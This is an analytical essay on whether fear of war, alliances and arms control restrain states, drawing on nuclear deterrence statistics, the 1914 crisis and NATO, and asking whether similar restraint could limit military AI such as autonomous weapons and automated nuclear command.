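# Fear of war, alliances and arms control as restraints on new weapons, and whether they can restrain military AI in time

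## How fear of war can restrain states, and how new weapons change it

States sometimes hold back from a war, or from using a weapon, because they fear what would follow. This fear can also lead them to form alliances or sign treaties with enemies. Historians and political scientists have studied this restraint mostly in the case of nuclear weapons. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments and researchers hope that states will show similar restraint with it.

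That hope raises the questions of whether restraint based on fear limits conflict and whether it can come in time for military AI. Fear has probably helped to keep nuclear-armed states from all-out war with one another, and it has kept a few weapons largely out of use, but smaller wars have continued. For military AI, there may still be time to agree on a few narrow limits that would require states to give up little, such as keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. For most other military uses of AI, diplomacy has been slower than the technology.

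Military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use, includes systems that sift intelligence, plan logistics or propose targets to a human officer. It also includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has switched them on. AI can also help to attack or defend computer networks, and it could be used in nuclear command, where the extreme case is a machine that orders a launch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

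### From fear to restraint

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can do this alone, without a treaty. It needs the means to hurt an attacker, which for a nuclear power includes a second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack). The attacker must also believe that the state would use those means.

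Alliances make an attack riskier by adding other states' forces to the victim's own. Extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally, is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for oneself, because the protector may bring about its own ruin by retaliating. *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, by the political scientist Jervis, describes how this problem troubled American planners in Cold War Europe. They also faced the stability–instability paradox, the idea that safety from all-out nuclear war makes smaller or indirect wars between nuclear states more tempting.

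Arms control consists of agreed limits between potential enemies on developing, building, deploying or using weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard account in 1961, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They held that military relations with an enemy contain "strong elements of mutual interest", because both sides gain from avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one comes. Jervis notes that even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin's claim was bolder than it now sounds because it located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

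States also keep to limits on weapons largely out of fear. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply mainly because they expect rivals to answer a breach in kind, and that an agreement's legal status matters little. But a state can only answer a breach it notices, so arms control needs verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, such as inspections, satellites and data exchanges. Inspections that reassure a rival can also show it a state's weak points, which is one reason arms control is rare. AI makes verification harder because a weapon that uses it may look just like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after an inspection.

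### How much fear is enough?

A little arithmetic shows how the size of a threatened loss and the chance of suffering it work together. Suppose that an attacker gains G if nobody retaliates and loses L if someone does, and that it puts the probability of retaliation at r. It attacks when (1 − r)G is greater than rL. Rearranged, that means it attacks when r is below G/(G + L). Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, derives the same threshold using different letters. With G fixed at 10, it moves a long way as the loss changes:

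| Loss if someone retaliates (L) | The attack is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 4 | 71% |

The top row shows the case of catastrophic weapons, where an attacker who is 98% sure that the threat is a bluff should still not attack. For the same reason, a threat can work even when nobody would deliberately carry it out. Jervis uses Schelling's phrase for this, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A limited fight might escalate to all-out war against everyone's wishes, and a small chance of that is enough to frighten both sides.

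In the bottom row, the attacker risks little, perhaps because it has sent replaceable machines. The defender must then persuade the attacker that retaliation is much more likely than not.

That is a hard test for an alliance whose members must agree before they retaliate. Suppose four allies owned their deterrent jointly (no such alliance exists; American nuclear weapons in Europe stay under American control). Each ally has an 80% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack, and a 5% chance of mistaking an accident for an attack and voting to retaliate. If the vote must be unanimous, the alliance retaliates after a real attack only 41% of the time. That deters an attacker who stands to lose 40, but not one who stands to lose 4. If any single member can trigger retaliation, the chance of retaliating after a real attack rises to 99.8%, but the chance of retaliating after an accident rises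 to over 18%. If three of the four must agree, the chances are 82% after a real attack and about 0.05% after an accident. These numbers are only an illustration, but Aambø's simulations of a four-member coalition also usually favoured a majority rule. The simulations assume that members judge independently and vote honestly, which Aambø admits is unlikely in a real crisis.

### When machines take the soldiers' place

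*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that AI could make war more likely by reducing the aggressor's casualties, which are what keep endless war politically unfeasible. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy, is more guarded. It models a confrontation between major powers over a third country and finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the odds of success, lowering the economic cost, or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also finds that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention in one scenario, which casts some doubt on the idea that voters will readily accept a war if their own soldiers don't have to fight it.

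Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, doubts that wars fought with AI will keep losses low. In Ukraine both sides have drones, and the result has been attrition. AI reduces an attacker's exposure at the front, but it also helps the defender destroy things, so losses could rise or fall. Lindsay also worries that a state that punishes an enemy with robots may look unwilling to risk its soldiers' lives, and that the enemy may then attack civilians to test its resolve. Lindsay also argues that a weapon that depends on surprise is a poor deterrent, because revealing it lets the other side prepare a defence.

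Some evidence points in the opposite direction. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports three studies, with British members of parliament among the participants, that compared automated nuclear threats with ordinary ones. The results were inconsistent, but each study gave at least some sign that automation makes a threat more effective. This may be because people back down when they are unsure what a machine will do. So the bottom row is a real possibility, but it is far from a forecast. Much depends on whether the defender can still reach something the attacker values more than its machines.

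### What the threshold leaves out

The inequality describes a deliberate choice, and war can start without one. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit about accidental war than analysts had. According to an account that Jervis quotes, President Kennedy feared human error more than Soviet intentions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Restraint can also end by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could leave leaders less time to catch such errors.

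The formula also treats a state as a single person, but leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers this very important in practice, although his theory sets it aside. A ruler who already ignores casualties has a small L with or without robots. If robots do weaken the fear of war, they should weaken it most where the public punishes leaders for losses.

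Misperception matters more as war gets cheaper, as Fearon's example of two states dividing $100 can show. Either state can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth $30 to each. Both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split will satisfy both. Now suppose each side overestimates its chances only slightly, at 55%. If war costs each side $20, each will settle for $35, and a deal is easy. If war costs each side only $2, each holds out for $53, and $100 is not enough to satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

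The formula also assumes that a state loses nothing by not attacking, but a declining state may expect to lose some amount, W, by waiting. It then attacks when r is below (G + W)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 1,000 and W at 200, the threshold rises from about 1% to 21%, so a threat that was ample before may now fail. Fearon calls this a commitment problem because the rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength but cannot bind itself to that promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, and suggests that powerful AI could create the same problem. Reassurance might be enough to stop rivals from striking early if they are unsure of US intentions, but it looks hard if they are already convinced that the United States would abuse its advantage.

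### Shared fear and one-sided fear

This suggests that what states fear matters as much as how strongly they fear it. When both sides share a fear of the same outcome, such as a nuclear war that would ruin them both, each has a reason to help the other avoid it. If a state fears its rival's power, the fear is one-sided, and the obvious response is to build up its own power.

One-sided fear leads to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they arm too. At worst, the result is what Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first brings a great advantage and war seems likely, even a peaceful state may attack, because it no longer expects peace if it waits. But conciliation can also fail. Jervis compares the outbreak of war in 1914, which many blame on threats and insecurity, with Britain's later accommodation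 of Germany, which ended in war 25 years after the first.

More weapons also do not reliably mean more safety. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel show in a formal model that weapons clearly deter when both sides see the situation the same way. When their assessments differ, adding weapons can increase safety at some stock sizes and reduce it at others.

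An AI race could involve both kinds of fear. Rendall and colleagues distinguish the danger of being overtaken by a rival from the danger of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fear of being overtaken drives a race, but fear of losing control could restrain it, because the winner would be in as much danger as the loser. This restraint would work only if both governments believed in the danger.

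### What "limits conflict" and "in time" mean

Fear can limit conflict by making wars rarer, making them less destructive, or reducing the use of one weapon, and it can do one of these without the others. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe largely kept poison gas off the battlefield, though Japan used it in China, and the war was still the deadliest in history. The frequency and deadliness of conflict can also move in opposite directions. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years. A 12% rise in a country's military spending was associated with a chance of conflict about 2% lower ten years later, and with 1.8% more battle deaths a year in the conflicts that did occur. Most of the decline was in civil conflicts, so the study is only a rough guide to rivalry between great powers. Still, its finding that even large increases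 in the cost of war do little to prevent it is a reason not to take the threshold formula too literally.

Restraint comes in time if states accept it before their military plans depend too heavily on a weapon for them to give it up. Lamberth and Scharre note that it may be easier to ban a weapon that armies do not yet rely on, as states did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Acting early is also risky, because nobody yet knows how the weapon will work in war. Before the First World War, for example, maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to comply, but found that a surfaced submarine was an easy target even for a lightly armed freighter.

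Diplomacy was also slow in that period. The leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. Military AI is moving faster. The US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, according to the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, which also cites early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. States may soon have too much to lose by giving up some autonomous weapons.

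## Nuclear deterrence and the wars that did not happen after 1945

Nuclear weapons threaten larger losses than any other weapon, so if fear restrains states anywhere, it should restrain those that face nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years without openly fighting each other, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought an all-out war. Fear of nuclear weapons is probably part of the reason, but it is hard to say how large a part, because few states have had these weapons and much else changed in 1945.

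### The case for a nuclear peace

Until 1945, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could devastate the enemy's population. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons ended this sequence, because a country can now lose on the battlefield and still ruin the winner. A country with second-strike capability can do this even after suffering a nuclear attack. If a surprise attack destroyed 98% of a state's 500 warheads, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities. Having many more warheads therefore gains an attacker little unless it can find and destroy virtually all of its enemy's warheads.

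Missile submarines made it nearly impossible to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. The United States sent its first ballistic-missile submarine on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable fleet by about 1970. It therefore took about twenty years from the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, for both sides to have forces that could clearly survive an attack. Once they did, neither had a pressing reason to fire first, which eased the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that had worried Schelling.

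The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went furthest, arguing that the world would become more stable if more countries had nuclear weapons. In 1914 a leader could imagine a quick, easy victory. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made this mistake much harder to make, because even a leader with poor judgement can see that losing a few cities would outweigh almost any gain. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, even a state certain of winning will prefer any deal to a war that costs it more than $100.

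Jervis put more weight on the fear that a crisis would escalate out of control, and leaders have often behaved as if they shared it. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea in the early 1950s, and the US government knew but kept quiet to avoid demands to retaliate. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments made concessions. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence. Nuclear weapons made little difference to how often crises occurred.

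The threat of nuclear retaliation is much weaker when only one side has the bomb and its survival is not at stake. China fought the United States in Korea fourteen years before its first nuclear test. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when many people believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. These attackers apparently thought that the chance of nuclear retaliation was negligible, and nobody used nuclear weapons against them.

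The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whose 1986 essay *The Long Peace* gave the period its name, listed nuclear weapons as only one of several explanations for the peace between the superpowers. With two dominant powers, each side had a fairly clear idea of what the other would defend. Spy satellites made a surprise attack harder to prepare. The Second World War, in which nuclear weapons were used only in the last days, had also shown how destructive a war between industrial powers could be without them.

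### Counting wars between nuclear states

Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from these other causes by comparing pairs of states, usually with one pair in one year (a "dyad-year") as the unit of observation. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states worldwide and found that the odds of war fell steeply when both had nuclear weapons, while disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. Rauchhaus also found more risk-taking in minor disputes between nuclear states, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

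Rauchhaus estimated that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reran the analysis with the same data and code and found that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Nuclear pairs were also not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict, once the analysis accounted for how often they had clashed before both had the bomb. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight, since most are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway.

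The raw numbers explain much of the disagreement. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts from Rauchhaus's data:

| | Dyad-years without war | Dyad-years with war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,752 | 62 |

Other pairs of states went to war about once in every 7,300 dyad-years. At that rate, 805 dyad-years would produce about 0.11 wars. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be roughly a 90% chance of seeing no war between nuclear states, so the zero in the table was the likely result either way.

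The absence of wars between nuclear states also causes problems for logistic regression, the usual statistical model. The model can always fit the data slightly better by making the supposed effect of nuclear weapons stronger, so the estimate grows without limit. Researchers prevent this by adding an assumption about which effects are plausible, but with so little data, that assumption can decide the result. In the simplest case, one popular correction amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. The estimated chance of war between nuclear states then becomes 0.5 in 806, about four and a half times the rate for other pairs, even though the data contain no wars between them.

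*Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2023) says that Bell and Miller used an estimator of this general kind. An earlier paper, *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey 2017), found that the popular correction often gives smaller effects and more confident conclusions than even a very sceptical researcher would assume at the outset. So Bell and Miller were right to reject the figure of 2.7 million, but their own result is weak evidence that nuclear weapons make no difference.

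Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, so a better comparison group might help. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) argue in *No paradox here?* that pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey cannot show how nuclear rivals would have behaved without nuclear weapons. On their scale of armed disputes, nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 between 1954 and 2010, and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. If nuclear pairs would also have gone to war 25 times as often as ordinary ones, 805 dyad-years should have produced about 2.7 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 6%. That looks more like deterrence, but the multiplier is a guess, and nuclear weapons may themselves have caused some of the disputes it is based on.

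A single contested case could also reverse the result. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, and more than 1,000 people died, which is the usual threshold for a war. If the top row of the table included Kargil, pairs of nuclear states would have fought about once in 800 dyad-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs.

Disputes short of war are common enough to give firmer answers than wars do. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, apparently because new nuclear powers widened their interests and quarrelled with states they had not fought before. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, objected that this analysis lumped very different pairs of states together. When Suh reanalysed the data with methods that allow for those differences, the evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive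 became much less robust. Suh did find a robust deterrent effect, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. This agrees with Beardsley and Asal's finding about crises, and it is probably the best statistical evidence that fear of nuclear weapons restrains states.

Nuclear-armed states that avoid fighting each other directly may still fight more indirectly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. When they included a measure of it, they found significantly more indirect conflict between states that both had nuclear weapons. Such conflict can include arming proxies, training a partner's army, covert action and cyber operations, according to a summary of their work in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*.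 The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States later armed Afghan fighters against Soviet forces.

Nuclear states also tend to be rich, powerful and interested in distant regions, so they might have fought through proxies even without the bomb. If fear of nuclear war did push them towards proxies, it spared their own cities partly by shifting the fighting and deaths to Vietnam, Afghanistan and elsewhere.

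### Did war itself change after 1945?

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether the whole record of war is compatible with no change after 1945. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset's model assumes that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, about one every two years. Their sizes follow a power law, so most wars are fairly small but a few are vastly larger. The model produces long quiet periods by chance, because the worst wars are rare and come at irregular intervals.

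Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars did become less frequent:

| Wars that began in | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see whether luck could explain the change, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical record. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, as there was after 1940. So the long peace could easily be luck. If large wars kept coming only once every 12.8 years, the pattern would have to last about 100 more years to stand out clearly from chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades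 shorter, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has since led to a war well above the threshold for a large war.

With only 95 wars, the test can miss a real improvement, and Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. More importantly for deterrence, the test covers every war between states, so it counts the Iran–Iraq war just as it would have counted a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons could have prevented every war between nuclear rivals without changing the global pattern enough for Clauset to detect it. Clauset also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would hide the improvement in the totals.

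A test of great-power wars alone would have even fewer cases. If such wars used to break out once every 25 years on average, the chance of none in the 73 years since the Korean War, in which the United States fought China, would be only about 5%. If they used to break out once every 50 years, the chance would be 23%. The result depends on which earlier wars one counts, and even a clear result would not show whether nuclear weapons or something else had kept the peace.

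Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did find a shift around 1950. Their data include civil wars as well as wars between states, which gave them many more cases. Their method lists the wars by starting date and looks for points where the pattern of war sizes changes. It applies a penalty for each extra change, which makes it less likely to mistake random noise for a change. When they first tested the method on invented data with known changes, no single penalty was reliable, so they trusted a change most when it appeared under two different penalties.

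The clearest changes in the sizes of wars came around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, with others around the 1830s and in 1994. This is better evidence of change than Clauset found, but nuclear weapons alone do not easily explain it. The period from 1910 to 1950 may have been unusually violent, in which case the world partly returned to normal afterwards. The change in 1994 came just after the Cold War, when the superpowers had stopped arming opposite sides in many civil wars. The method also considers only the sizes of wars, not how often they begin, so it cannot show that nuclear weapons prevented any.

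Whether war has declined also depends on how one counts the dead. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, analysed 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. Using total battle deaths, the estimated probability of a decline, averaged across wars of different sizes, never rose above 0.37. When van Weezel divided deaths by the world's population, it rose above 0.66, and 1947 became the most likely turning point. Clauset objects that this calculation implies that a war in Yemen should become deadlier when Canada's population grows. The objection is fair if the question is what causes wars, but deaths per head are a better measure of a person's risk of dying in one, and that risk has probably fallen.

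### Smaller wars between nuclear states

In the 1960s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance would make smaller wars more likely, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox. In a made-up example, a weak state wants a piece of disputed land worth 10 to it and would lose 4 if its attack failed. If neither side has nuclear weapons, the stronger neighbour can respond with its whole army, so the attack has only a 10% chance of success. The weak state would lose 2.6 on average, so it does not attack. If both have nuclear weapons, the neighbour fights only locally, because a full invasion might lead to a nuclear war, and the weak state's chance of success rises to 50%. The attack is now worth 3 on average, before counting the nuclear risk. If the weak state would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war and the limited war has a 0.1% chance of becoming nuclear, the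 attack is still worth about 2. If that chance is 0.5%, the attack is worth about −2, and fear of nuclear war again restrains the weak state.

So the paradox depends on both sides trusting that a small war will stay small. Jervis doubted that an attacker could ever be sure of this. In a formal model by the political scientist Robert Powell, which guides Bailo and Goldsmith's analysis, the attacker also chooses how much force to use. More force improves its chances in a limited war but makes nuclear escalation more likely. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude from the model that nuclear weapons should embolden an attacker mainly when it is weaker than its opponent but cares more about the issue, as Pakistan arguably does over Kashmir.

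The 1999 Kargil conflict seems to be a case in which nuclear deterrence kept a war limited. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces occupied positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to push them out but kept its own forces from crossing the line. Gerchicoff (2013) argues in *Restraining Kargil* that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting never became a full-scale war.

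The evidence about India's motives is thinner. The Indian army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, said that political leaders held back mainly to win international support. The scholar Sumit Ganguly finds this hard to believe, because the Indian public was angry, an election was coming and the government was willing to use force. He infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the main reason. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to settle the matter. India may also have had both reasons, and foreign governments may have pressed for restraint partly because they feared a nuclear war.

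Bailo and Goldsmith tried to estimate what would have happened without the bomb. For each of three pairs of nuclear-armed states, they built an artificial twin by combining other pairs of states, weighted so that its history of conflict resembled the real pair's before both sides had nuclear weapons. The twin for India and Pakistan was about 57% Egypt and Israel and 32% Greece and Turkey, with small contributions from two Latin American pairs. After 1990, the year they give for Pakistan's first nuclear weapons, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply, while the twin's hardly changed. They found no similar rise between China and India after 1988, or between North Korea and the United States after 2006, although they had only four years of data for the North Korean case.

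This is a clever way around the lack of good comparisons, but the twin for India and Pakistan is questionable. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so a twin made mostly from them may have been too peaceful by the 1990s. The violence in Kashmir also had local causes. Still, the broader lesson that India and Pakistan are an unusual case is probably right. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, they account for about 2% of the dyad-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, but for more than a quarter of the conflict. A theory that relies so heavily on one pair should be applied elsewhere with caution.

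India showed much less restraint in 2025. In April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan itself as well as in Pakistani-administered Kashmir. For four days India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, and Indian strikes hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. Both countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

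Neither side invaded and both stopped within days, which is some reason for optimism. But India had gone much further than at Kargil without setting off a nuclear war, and the next government in a similar crisis may conclude that it can safely go further still. Nuclear fear may partly explain the speed of the fighting. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which the length of a conventional war affects the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange, giving states a reason to use more force to finish quickly. The model predicts fewer but more aggressive conflicts in the nuclear age. The 2025 conflict was short and intense, though hardly decisive.

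Fear of nuclear war has limited which countries fight in Ukraine more than it has limited the scale of the fighting. After Russia invaded in 2022, NATO countries gave Ukraine weapons, training and intelligence but did not send their own armies to fight, partly because they feared a war with Russia. In the first years of the war, Russia did not openly attack the bases in NATO countries that the weapons passed through. This is the kind of indirect conflict that Atwell and Logan describe. Russia's nuclear weapons probably helped it invade without fighting NATO, but they did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from sending troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024 or attacking Russian strategic bombers with drones in 2025.

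### False alarms and luck

A nuclear war could begin with a false alarm, and none of these arguments covers that case. They apply only to wars that begin with a decision, or at least with a fight that gets out of hand. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

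People caught other false alarms before anyone fired. In 1979 American computers displayed a massive Soviet attack after someone loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Sceptics of deterrence think the world has simply been lucky, and the length of the peace does little to prove them wrong. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year since 1949, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without one would be about 46%. With a yearly risk of 2% it would be 21%, and with a risk of 0.1% it would be 93%. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it fits both a small risk and one that most people would find intolerable.

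Deterrence theorists reply that false alarms have been less dangerous than they sound. A state with second-strike capability can wait to see whether the missiles are real, because it can still retaliate if they are. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and others would have had to make further decisions before Moscow fired. He also followed the logic of deterrence in reasoning that no sensible government would start a nuclear war with five missiles and leave the enemy able to retaliate with thousands. On this view, people caught the mistakes because they feared nuclear war and had good reason to doubt that the other side would start one.

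That is a good reply to the claim that luck explains everything, but a few narrow escapes cannot show that the system is safe. If each of four alarms had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would still have been 66%. Both sides also kept missiles in silos that an attack could destroy, which gave them a reason to fire before the incoming warheads arrived. A government that trusts deterrence because it thinks its rival would never attack may be wrong about that in a crisis, when a false alarm matters most.

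Deterrence is also hard to maintain without this danger. If leaders avoid small wars because the fighting might get out of control, there has to be some real chance that it will. Making nuclear forces safer reduces the risk of an accidental war, but by Snyder's argument it could also make a limited war more tempting.

Whether deterrence is worth the risk depends on how likely nuclear war is each year. In Clauset's model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years, a yearly risk of roughly 0.6%. If deterrence prevented all such wars but created a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, it would replace them with a catastrophe that was more frequent and probably deadlier. If the nuclear risk were 0.1%, deterrence would save lives on average as long as a nuclear war killed fewer than about six times as many people as one of the world wars that deterrence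 prevented.

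## Alliances in 1914, in NATO and in the statistics

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so those that fear a stronger neighbour often look for allies instead. In a defence pact, states promise to help one another if attacked, which should deter attackers. Yet in 1914 Europe's alliances helped to turn a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a war that killed about nine million soldiers. NATO's record looks far better. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has invaded a European member since the alliance was founded in 1949. Statistical studies of other alliances have produced conflicting results, which at best suggest a modest deterrent effect, mainly for strictly defensive pacts.

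### How a local war spread in 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia but feared that Russia would come to Serbia's aid. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised German support whatever Austria-Hungary chose to do, an assurance historians call the "blank cheque". Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. A week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too.

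The treaties did not require most of this. Germany had promised in 1879 to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack, but not to back an attack on Serbia. No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia, and Britain had no defence pact with France or Russia. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but as Benson (2011) points out in *Unpacking Alliances*, the members of that alliance owed one another help only against an unprovoked attack, and each could judge for itself who had provoked whom. Italy stayed out, and in 1915 it joined the other side.

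The other powers did more than they had promised, partly because they feared losing their allies. German leaders saw Austria-Hungary as their only dependable partner among the great powers and thought it might fall apart if Serbia went unpunished. French leaders feared that they would one day face Germany alone if they did not support Russia. Glenn Snyder later described this as a security dilemma within alliances. A state that holds back may lose its ally, but firm support may encourage the ally to take risks and draw the state into a war it would rather avoid, which political scientists call entrapment.

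In 1914, mobilisation plans left leaders little time to reconsider. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's larger but slower army was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany waited made this plan less likely to work. So when Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German leaders treated it as the start of a war, although Russian troops could have stayed behind their own border for weeks. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. Germany's only plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

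These leaders did fear a general war. The Tsar called off general mobilisation on 29 July, then ordered it again the next day, and the German chancellor urged Austria-Hungary to stop once it had taken Belgrade. But Moltke was meanwhile urging Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia, and German generals expected Russia to be too strong to beat by about 1917. In the formula for when an attack looks worthwhile, their expected loss from waiting (W) had become large, and many of them hoped the war would be short.

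Historians still argue about how much blame the alliances deserve. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had deliberately risked a European war to expand their power. If Fischer was right, the alliances better explain why so many countries fought than why the war began. Britain was also slow to signal that it might fight. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, gave Germany no clear warning until 29 July, so for most of the crisis German leaders could hope that Britain would stay out.

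Firm alliances can also make a crisis more dangerous once it has begun. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examines disputes that outsiders started with members of defensive alliances. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate, presumably because a state that doubts its allies is readier to compromise. Russia's behaviour fits this pattern. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, France gave Russia little support, and Russia backed down. In 1914 Russia was much surer of French support and did not back down.

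### What protected NATO's members

Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member has to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The United States would not accept an automatic commitment, because only Congress can declare war. Benson treats similar wording in America's 1954 treaty with Taiwan as a promise that the United States might intervene. The alliance between France and Russia was much stricter on paper and specified how many soldiers each would send against Germany.

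NATO made up for the loose wording of its treaty with troops. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Western Europe during the Cold War. Schelling asked what the small Western garrison in Berlin could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." After those deaths, an American president would have found it very hard to stay out of the war.

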